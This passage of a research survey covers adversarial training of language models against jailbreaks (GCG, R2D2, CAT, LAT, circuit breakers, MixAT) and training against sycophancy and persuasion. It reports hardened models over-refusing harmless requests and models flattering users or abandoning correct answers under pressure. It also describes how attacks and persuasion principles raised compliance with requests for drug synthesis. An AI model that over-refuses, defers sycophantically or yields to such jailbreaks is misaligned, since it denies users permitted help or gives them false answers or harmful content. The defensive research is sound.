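Training a model on optimised text takes a lot of computation. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) did this in *HarmBench* with a method called R2D2, which uses attacks from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. GCG uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements for those tokens, tests the candidates, keeps the best and repeats. One attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip.

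R2D2 trains the model on eight attacks at each of 500 steps. Making every attack from scratch would take about 1,300 chip-hours, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and reuses them. At each step, it improves eight of them with five more rounds of search against the current model, then trains the model on the results. Every 50 steps, it restarts a fifth of the pool from scratch to keep the attacks varied. Training still took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours.

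The loss has three parts. The "away" part makes the harmful completion less likely, the "toward" part makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third part trains the model on ordinary chat.

GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and a related method, TAP, which both use readable attacks. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores conversations out of 10, the R2D2 model got 6.0 and a comparable Mistral model got 6.5.

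### Perturbing the input embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which keeps the three kinds of loss but replaces the text search. A model first converts each input token into an embedding, a list of typically thousands of numbers. CAT adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token in a harmful prompt. The length of δᵢ is at most ε, which was 5% or 7.5% of the average embedding length for the 7-billion-parameter models.

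A change this small probably never turns one word's embedding into another's, so the training includes no actual rewordings. Only experiments can show whether the resistance carries over to text.

The inner loop finds the perturbation. It starts from the prompt x and a harmful completion y⁻, and repeats this step ten times, keeping δ within the limit:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid E(x) + \delta^{t})\big)$$

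E(x) is the list of embeddings and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ measures how the log-probability of the harmful completion changes as each number in δ changes. As in the early attacks on images, the update uses only the gradient's signs, so every number in δ moves by the same amount.

For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (3, 4). Its length is 5, and ε is 10% of that, or 0.5. Suppose the gradient is (0.8, −0.2), so raising the first number or lowering the second helps the attack. With α = 0.4, the step gives δ = (0.4, −0.4). Its length is 0.57, which exceeds ε, so the attack shrinks it to (0.35, −0.35). The embedding becomes (3.35, 3.65). The log-probability rises by about 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.35, which makes the harmful completion about 1.4 times as likely. In a real model, small gains like this add up over thousands of numbers for every token in the prompt.

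The outer loop then holds the finished perturbation δ* fixed and updates the model:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid E(x)+\delta^*) + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big]$$

The harmless target y⁺ is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The last term trains the model, without perturbation, to give a good answer y_u to an ordinary request x_u. There are seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. The full objective is again min-max, except that the attacker aims for a particular harmful completion instead of the highest loss on the correct answer.

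The second term has no lower limit, because training can always make the harmful completion less likely. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and the resulting models stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cutoff beyond which reducing the term further has almost no effect on the loss.

The paper also tests a variant called CAPO, which uses a loss similar to DPO's. The loss compares the model under attack with a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt. Staying close to the copy helps the model remain useful, so CAPO doesn't need ordinary training examples.

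### What continuous training achieved

The table gives some of the 2024 results. The attack success rates come from 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks by combining and altering earlier ones. "Harmless answered" is the share of 40 simple requests, such as asking for a story or a cake recipe, that the model did not refuse.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered | MT-Bench |
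|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, none | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |

Resistance to perturbed embeddings carried over unevenly to text attacks. CAT did little or nothing against PAIR on these two models. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without perturbations, the model became hardly more resistant to GCG, so the benefit came from the perturbations rather than the extra practice at refusing.

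R2D2's low score on harmless requests reveals a fault that didn't show in its MT-Bench score. The model had learned to refuse requests written in the blunt, imperative style of its training prompts. It refused "Tell me a story", but if asked politely it would tell a story or explain how to build a bomb. Standard knowledge tests didn't reveal this because researchers usually run them without the chat formatting used in deployment. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

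CAPO and CAT need far less computing than R2D2, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes through the model for R2D2, 299 times as many as the roughly 553,000 for CAPO. Their count assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500. The gap is smaller in dollars. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

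### Perturbing the hidden layers

The embeddings are only a model's first internal numbers. Each layer then takes a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs this list partway through the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) expected this to work better than perturbing the embeddings because the later numbers represent features more abstract than individual words.

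They treat the model as two functions. The first, f, turns the prompt into hidden numbers, and the second, g, turns those into a response. The attacker adds δ between the two, choosing it to minimise:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(y^- \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\big(1 - P(y^+ \mid g(f(x)+\delta))\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The first term makes the harmful completion more likely and the second makes the refusal less likely. The model then trains on the same loss with y⁺ and y⁻ swapped, plus a term for ordinary requests:

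$$L_{\text{model}} = -\log P\big(y^+ \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\big(1 - P(y^- \mid g(f(x)+\delta))\big) + L_{\text{benign}}$$

For jailbreaks, training adds perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own size limit. They are applied only to the prompt's tokens, because the attacker and the model train on different completions. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings from a later re-implementation: a limit of 6.0 on the perturbation's length and 16 steps to find it, followed by four updates to the model.

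For the training data, Mistral-7B wrote harmful requests, Zephyr-7B wrote answers that complied with them, and Llama 2 wrote refusals. The ordinary requests came from a public chat dataset. When training Llama 2, L_benign rewarded the dataset's own answers to these requests. When training Llama 3, it penalised differences between the hardened and original models' word predictions on them. The second method generally preserved ability better.

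The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with compute shown relative to refusal training alone. The last row combines embedding and hidden-layer perturbations. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU | Ordinary requests answered | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% | 100% | 0 |
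| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% | 100% | 1 |
| With perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% | 99.8% | 9 |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement on prefilling and GCG, but only training with perturbations lowered PAIR's success rate. The absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against the untrained model was 8.9% according to one automatic judge and 54.0% according to HarmBench's.

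On Llama 2, the method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer chip-hours. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an attacker that discouraged refusals without aiming for a harmful completion. Models trained against this attacker were much less resistant to GCG and prefilling.

### Refusal-feature adversarial training

If attacks all exploit the same internal weakness, a developer may not need to search for perturbations. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, looked for that weakness in the refusal feature, a direction in the residual stream that earlier research had linked to refusing. They computed this direction by averaging a layer's activations over many harmful prompts and subtracting the average over many harmless ones.

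They then examined successful attacks from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks. All four shifted the model's activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature, making harmful requests look more like harmless ones. When the researchers reset the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, almost all of the attacks stopped working. This is good evidence that one internal change can substitute for quite different attack texts, at least for these attacks on the three models tested.

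The training method removes the feature from harmful prompts and teaches the model to refuse anyway. At each layer:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here h is the list of numbers for the prompt's last token, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The middle term removes the part of h along that direction, and the last term replaces it with the average for harmless prompts. For example, if a harmful prompt scores 6 along the direction and harmless prompts average 1, the score becomes 1 and the rest of h stays the same. The model must then recognise the harmful request from other clues.

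The method recalculates the direction for each batch because the model changes during training. This takes two averages and a subtraction, whereas CAT and LAT take ten or more gradient steps. Yu and colleagues report that the method made three models more resistant to a range of attacks while preserving general abilities such as question answering.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) start from the internal numbers that a model produces while writing harmful text, and train the model so that it can no longer produce them. They don't simulate attacks, because they reason that whatever trick an attacker uses, the model still has to pass through such a state to write the harmful reply.

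The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, using two losses:

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, \mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \big\|\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - \mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The function rep gives a model's internal numbers for a text. The first loss applies to harmful text x_s and uses the cosine between the old and new models' numbers, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training lowers the cosine to 0, and ReLU sets negative values to 0 so that training doesn't lower it further. The second loss keeps the new model's numbers for ordinary text x_r close to the old model's. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and gradually moves half of it to the second.

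Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a harmful request would mainly produce the activations associated with refusing. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests and kept only the harmful replies. They also added refusals to the ordinary text so that the model kept the ability to refuse. If an attack gets past the refusal, the model's output tends to break down as the harmful reply begins.

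Averaged over ten tests, including plain requests with no attack, the success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. PAIR still succeeded 23.3% of the time. On Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. MT-Bench scores barely changed, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama. The ordinary text included XSTest's harmless requests, so a good score on that test would be weak evidence that these models don't over-refuse.

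In one of the tests, attackers who could change the embeddings directly succeeded 15.7% of the time against Mistral and 9.6% against Llama. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) raised the success rate to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. This shows that the models could still produce the harmful replies, and anyone who downloads an open model can change its embeddings. The result may not carry over to attackers who can only type, however, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that unlimited perturbations broke all of their own models too. These tests also did not include people who adapt over several turns of conversation, as real attackers can.

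### MixAT

*MixAT* combines text attacks with continuous ones. A paraphrasing method rewrites harmful requests using 40 persuasion strategies, and training then searches for the worst perturbation around the rewritten request instead of the plain one:

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

𝓡(x) is the set of paraphrases of x. A paraphrase can move the request much further than a perturbation could, and the perturbation then covers the area around the paraphrase with little compute. By default, half of the batches use paraphrases and half use plain requests.

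The experimenters also retrained or downloaded models hardened with earlier methods. They tested every model with several attacks on the same 40 harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if any attack worked. The table gives this worst-case success rate and the share of XSTest's harmless requests that each model answered.

| Training | Zephyr-7B, worst case | Zephyr-7B, harmless answered | Llama 3 8B, worst case | Llama 3 8B, harmless answered |
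|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | 90% | 98.0% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | – | – |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| LAT, retrained | 97.5% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Paraphrases and perturbations in separate batches | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 15% | 74.0% | 25% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15% | 47.6% |

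The older methods look much weaker here than in their own papers, mainly because an attacker who can try every attack needs only one to work. Some of the difference may come from the retraining. The LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released for Llama 3 did better, with a worst-case rate of 40%, but *MixAT* couldn't reproduce it with the published code. The released model answered only 63.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, although it had answered 99.8% of the ordinary requests in its developers' own test.

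MixAT is clearly more resistant than the others. But the hardened Llama model refused 60% of the harmless requests, and its MT-Bench score fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100. *MixAT* describes its results as a better balance between resistance and usefulness than earlier methods achieve. That is fair for Zephyr, but it's hard to call the Llama result a good balance. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, showed the same pattern. Its worst-case rate fell from 100% to 7.5%, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

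As with attackers that write text, training worked better when the attacks were updated as the model changed. When the experimenters instead prepared every attack in advance against the original model, the worst-case rate on Llama rose from 25% to 52.5%. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the training examples made the models even more resistant, but increased Zephyr's training time from about 2 hours to 16.

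Developers can also adjust the strength of the hardening after training. MixAT stores what the model learned in a separate set of weights, which developers can multiply by a constant before adding them to the original weights. On Zephyr, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the resistance with little loss of usefulness, while constants above 1 made the model refuse much more.

### Work in 2026

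Later research has tried to explain why perturbing embeddings helps against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer and derives a bound that links larger perturbations in training to better resistance to text attacks. Real language models are far more complicated, so the bound may explain why the method works on them but doesn't guarantee that it will. The paper also proposes an extra term for the training loss and tests it on six models and six attacks.

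*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result from 2025 about attacks that add a string of tokens to the prompt. The length of string that training protects against can grow with the square of the length used in training, so doubling the training length would quadruple the length covered. This helps explain how training on short attacks, which take little compute, could protect against longer ones of the same kind.

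*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) criticises LAT for training on too narrow a range of harmful behaviour and removes the fixed harmful completion that the attacker targets. The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues found that removing the target made their own method weaker, so an independent comparison of the two designs would be useful.

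Most of the team behind refusal-feature training worked at Meta, and one of Sheshadri's co-authors was at Anthropic. Their experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and are not evidence that either company trains its products this way. OpenAI's account of how it hardened GPT-5.6 describes attacks made of text and images.

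## Training models to resist persuasion without ignoring good arguments

When developers harden a model against jailbreaks or injections, they usually know in advance which requests it should refuse and which instructions it should ignore. The right response to persuasion is less clear, because a user who writes "I don't think that's right" may be mistaken or may have caught an error. A model that ignores every such message will keep its mistakes.

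Persuasion can cause two failures. A model may give up a correct answer because a user argues, insists, flatters it or claims to be an expert. It may also give in to the same pressure and grant a request that its rules forbid. The second failure is a jailbreak, and the model should refuse such requests however skilfully the user asks. On questions of fact, though, it should change its answer when the user is right.

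### How readily models give up correct answers

In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models hold on to facts throughout a conversation. Their dataset, Farm, pairs questions from public tests with false answers. After the model answers a question, an adversary argues for the false answer over several rounds, using logical arguments, emotional appeals or claims to credibility. The misinformation rate measures how often the model eventually adopts the false answer.

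Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, ran Farm on three open models. Logical arguments misled Mistral 7B in 44.0% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 54.4% and Llama 3.1 70B in 60.8%, so the largest model was the easiest to mislead. Claims to credibility misled the 8B model in 48.5% of cases and emotional appeals in 48.1%, only somewhat less often than logical arguments.

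Other tests found similar weaknesses. Tan, Chin and colleagues report in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o reached only 27.3% accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test under sustained misleading persuasion. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), casual but assertive rebuttals changed models' answers in 84.5% of cases, whether or not the original answer was correct. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resists the claim that the Earth is flat, but accepts it after the user makes the exchange a matter of personal trust. One conversation doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a recent reasoning model can give way on a well-established fact.

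Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model has really revised its answer or is only paying lip service. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to check this in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?* by testing GPT-4o-mini with 28 combinations of appeal and strategy, then asking the original question again without the persuasion. The paper includes several conversations in which the wrong answer persisted.

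### Social influence and forbidden requests

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles from the psychology of influence on GPT-4o-mini. According to GeekWire, the study covered 28,000 conversations in which the user asked the model for either an insult or instructions for a chemical synthesis. The model complied with 72.0% of requests that used one of the principles and 33.3% of control requests.

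Meincke and colleagues now call that study preliminary. Their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on. In each conversation, they asked the model how to make one of six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

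| Principle | What the persuasive prompt relies on | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The person asking is a famous scientist | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
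| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |

The rise was smaller than in 2025, but the two studies used different models and requests, so this is weak evidence that newer models resist better. The absolute rates are also a poor measure of how often these models help with drug synthesis in general, because Meincke and colleagues picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which makes a change easier to detect.

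In the controls, which used no persuasion, compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the setting of the request, a wider spread than any principle produced. The large effect of commitment may just come from the model continuing a pattern in the conversation. In the published example, the persuasive version includes an earlier answer in which the model complied, while the control has no earlier exchange.

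Reasoning did not prevent the effect, although the models sometimes identified what the user was doing. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Flattery had one of the two smallest effects.

Developers can treat this failure like any other jailbreak. MixAT, for example, already trains on harmful requests that a program has rewritten with persuasion strategies. Training a model to handle disputes over facts is harder, because the correct response depends on who is right.

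### Why rewarding stubbornness loses corrections

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and then challenges the answer. The model may be right or wrong, and the challenge may be sound or unsound:

| | Unsound challenge | Sound challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Model says Canberra, because parliament sits there | The user insists that it's Sydney. The model should keep its answer. | The user objects that the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague, yet the capital is Amsterdam. The model should keep its answer but give a better reason. |
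| Model says Sydney | The user insists that it's Melbourne. The model should not adopt Melbourne. | The user cites a government website that names Canberra. The model should change its answer. |

Suppose the model's first answer is right in 60 of 100 conversations and wrong in 40, and half of the challenges in each group are sound. A developer could reward the model for keeping its first answer or for ending with a correct one. The table shows how three models would score.

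| Model | First answers kept | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100 | 60 |
| Changes only when a sound challenge shows it to be wrong | 80 | 80 |
| Always gives way | 0 | 20 |

A reward for keeping the first answer favours the stubborn model, even though the second model is right more often. Rewarding correct final answers fixes this only if the training data includes conversations in which the model starts out wrong. If every training conversation comes from the top left cell, the first two models both earn the full reward, so training doesn't favour the one that responds to good arguments.

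Training can also make a model yield too easily. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model trained to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, which were always right, learned to confirm wrong answers as well. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports a similar effect after Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never declined a request. In negotiations with other models, its probability of conceding something on the first turn rose from 14% to 71%. Nothing in that data was adversarial, so a developer could weaken a model in this way without noticing.

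### Synthetic data against sycophancy

Sycophancy means tailoring an answer to the user's view even when that view is wrong. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) measured it in Google's Flan-PaLM models with 2,500 false sums. All but the smallest model disagreed with sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 nearly every time. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

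To train against this, Wei and colleagues turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims. For instance, a film review labelled positive yields the true claim that it is positive and the false claim that it isn't. A template then adds an invented professor who agrees or disagrees with the claim, and the model learns to give the correct answer either way.

Wei and colleagues first removed from the training data every claim that the model got wrong when it wasn't shown the user's opinion. If a model doesn't know whether claims are true, training on them may teach it to agree or disagree at random. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. With it, the model rejected nearly all false sums, although the training data contained no mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect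 that the filter had kept claims this model only guessed correctly. On questions of opinion, such as politics, the models repeated the user's view up to 10% less often after training.

This data trains the model to ignore a user's opinion when judging what is true, which is safe enough when the model can already answer correctly. In real conversations, people who state a fact are often right, so their opinion should count as some evidence when the model has low confidence in its answer. The filter removes many of the examples from which a model could learn this.

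*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a newer approach that trains a model on its own answers. The researchers record the model's answer to a plain question, then train it to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong option. This avoids copying answers from an older, weaker model. But the user is always wrong in this training data, and the test of general ability uses ordinary questions without any user opinion, so a model could do well on that test and still ignore every correction.

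Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They collected 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. After fine-tuning on data like that of Wei and colleagues, three models with about 7 billion parameters accepted between 27.4% and 46.7% of these corrections. The same models accepted 60.9% to 75.2% when they had not been trained against sycophancy and were instead prompted to think step by step.

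### Persuasion-balanced training

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built training data for both resisting and accepting persuasion by having two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, argue over trivia questions. Each model first answers without seeing the other's reply, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then take turns. When a model is trying to persuade, it writes separate replies using logic, emotion and credibility. When it is responding to persuasion, it writes one reply under a prompt to be accepting and another under a prompt to resist. These alternative replies split the conversation into a tree, and each branch ends when the two models agree or after four turns.

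Every reply y gets a score:

$$s(y) = \mathrm{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y')$$

Here correct(y) is 1 if reply y gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and c(y) is the set of replies that directly follow y. A reply therefore earns points for being right and for leading to right answers later.

Suppose one model has correctly answered that Australia's capital is Canberra, and the other argues for Sydney. If the first model resists, it scores 1 for its own answer, and if two of the three replies that follow also answer Canberra, the total is 3. If it accepts Sydney instead, the models agree, so the branch ends with a score of 0. The two replies form a preference pair, with resistance preferred. When a model with the wrong answer is given the right one on the last turn, accepting it scores 1 and resisting scores 0, so acceptance is preferred.

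Because agreement ends a branch, a model that accepts a correction early earns no further points, while one that keeps arguing can earn points from its partner's correct replies. This scoring may have put some bad examples into the data.

Resistance pairs were more common, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of them to balance the two kinds. After filtering, they had 3,554 training pairs. They fine-tuned each model on the better replies, then trained it with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained other versions only to accept or only to resist.

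The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B. The first two columns come from a test in which half of the conversations push the model from a right answer to a wrong one, and half do the reverse. The last two give accuracy on trivia questions before and after the user says "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted | Farm misinformation rate | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
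|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The resist-only model scored best on Farm, but it accepted few corrections and kept no more right answers than the untrained model. In some training runs it learned to refuse to answer questions at all. Its accuracy hardly fell after a challenge because it was already low.

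Training in both directions worked much better, and conversations between 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were enough to improve one with 70 billion. The smaller models gained less. Llama 3.1 8B kept 61.7% of its right answers, up from 27.1%, but accepted about as many corrections as before. Mistral 7B also kept more right answers, but the share of corrections it accepted fell from 65.6% to 59.2%, which contradicts Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' claim that balanced training consistently improved both directions.

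Both smaller models also did worse on the part of Farm that uses common misconceptions, where Mistral's misinformation rate rose from 31.1% to 55.2%. Llama 8B's trivia accuracy before any challenge fell from 61.6% to 54.7%.

Balanced training also helped models work together. When a 70B and an 8B model without this training discussed trivia questions, the team's accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower if the 70B model answered first than if the 8B model did. Answering second gave the weaker model the first chance to change its partner's answer. After the 70B model received balanced training, the order mattered much less and average accuracy rose from 71.7% to about 74%. On multi-step common-sense reasoning questions, which were not part of the training, the gap between the two orders shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8.

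To find out what makes a trained model change its answer, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict the changes in Llama 8B from six measurements. Two of them, the probabilities the model gives to its current answer and to the alternative, were enough to predict 95.9% of cases. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference.

This explains why confident nonsense has less effect on the trained model. It also suggests that a user with strong evidence for something surprising might still fail to convince it, because the training rewards right answers whatever the quality of the argument, and the model seems to learn to pick whichever answer it already finds more plausible. Trivia questions are a poor test of whether such evidence can persuade the model, since a large model has usually seen the answer before.

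### Rewarding useful steps of reasoning

Beigi and colleagues took a different approach with SMART, which trains the reasoning that comes before the answer. A tree search generates many lines of reasoning about each challenged question, trying more alternatives where the model is less certain. Each step then earns a reward for how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer:

$$r_t = H_{t-1} - H_t$$

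H_t is the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's answer after it has read the conversation and reasoned up to step t. If four options seem equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. A step that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, so it earns a reward of 1. A step that made the model confident in a wrong answer would also lower the entropy, so the method adds a reward for a correct final answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these lines of reasoning and their rewards.

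The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first column gives accuracy when the user's question contains a false claim. The untrained model scored 56.7% without the false claim and 11.5% with it.

| Method | Accuracy despite a false claim | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% |
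| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Prompting the model to reason made it more sycophantic, probably because it used the extra steps to justify what the user had said. SMART improved on fine-tuning in both columns. The user was wrong in the training problems, so the SMART-trained model stayed open to good corrections without having trained on any. This suggests that one-sided data doesn't always make a model stubborn, although the corrections in this test were gentle suggestions without supporting arguments.

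SMART's resistance also depended partly on how the challenge was worded. The trained Llama 2 model was right 51.6% of the time with the usual challenge, but only 38.9% of the time when Beigi and colleagues rephrased it.

### Resistance and openness in 2026

Even a challenge that gives no reason can be useful. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and counted changes in both directions. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy changes by:

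$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Qwen3-4B answered 66.0% of questions correctly before it was challenged. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens in reply to a challenge, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). When limited to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell slightly. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make challenges seem only harmful, and a developer who relies on it may train away the model's useful habit of reconsidering its answers.

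The formula also implies that a challenge lowers accuracy on average when the model's initial accuracy is above c/(c + k), or about 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. The expected loss grows as initial accuracy rises further above that point.

Lee then tried to suppress caving by adding a fixed direction to Qwen3-4B's activations. When the model had no room to reason, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same. All of Lee's models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

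Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar link in much stronger models. They added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and varied who made the suggestion. Half of the suggestions were wrong, and the other half corrected a mistake the model had made. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A test that measured only deference to users would have made Opus look far less sycophantic than Sonnet, but would have missed how rarely Opus accepted good evidence.

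The models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that only an independent grader would see their answers. This counts against the idea that they agree mainly to please the user. Shapira and colleagues argue that the models treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. The researchers would judge a change of answer by how well the evidence available at the time supported it, since credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. Balanced training instead judges the change by whether the final answer is right.

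System prompts that warned models against sycophancy made them defer less to both users and reliable sources. In each of two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues also set to zero 1,000 weights chosen only for their role in sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, while their other abilities stayed largely intact. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from outside sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights.

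These interventions are cruder than training on examples of both behaviours, and Llama 3.1 70B improved at both when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained it that way. Shapira and colleagues also expect that separating the two behaviours will take targeted training. They found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with overpraising a user's work or endorsing a user's moral views, so developers may have to train against that flattery separately.

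## Whether training carries over to new kinds of attack

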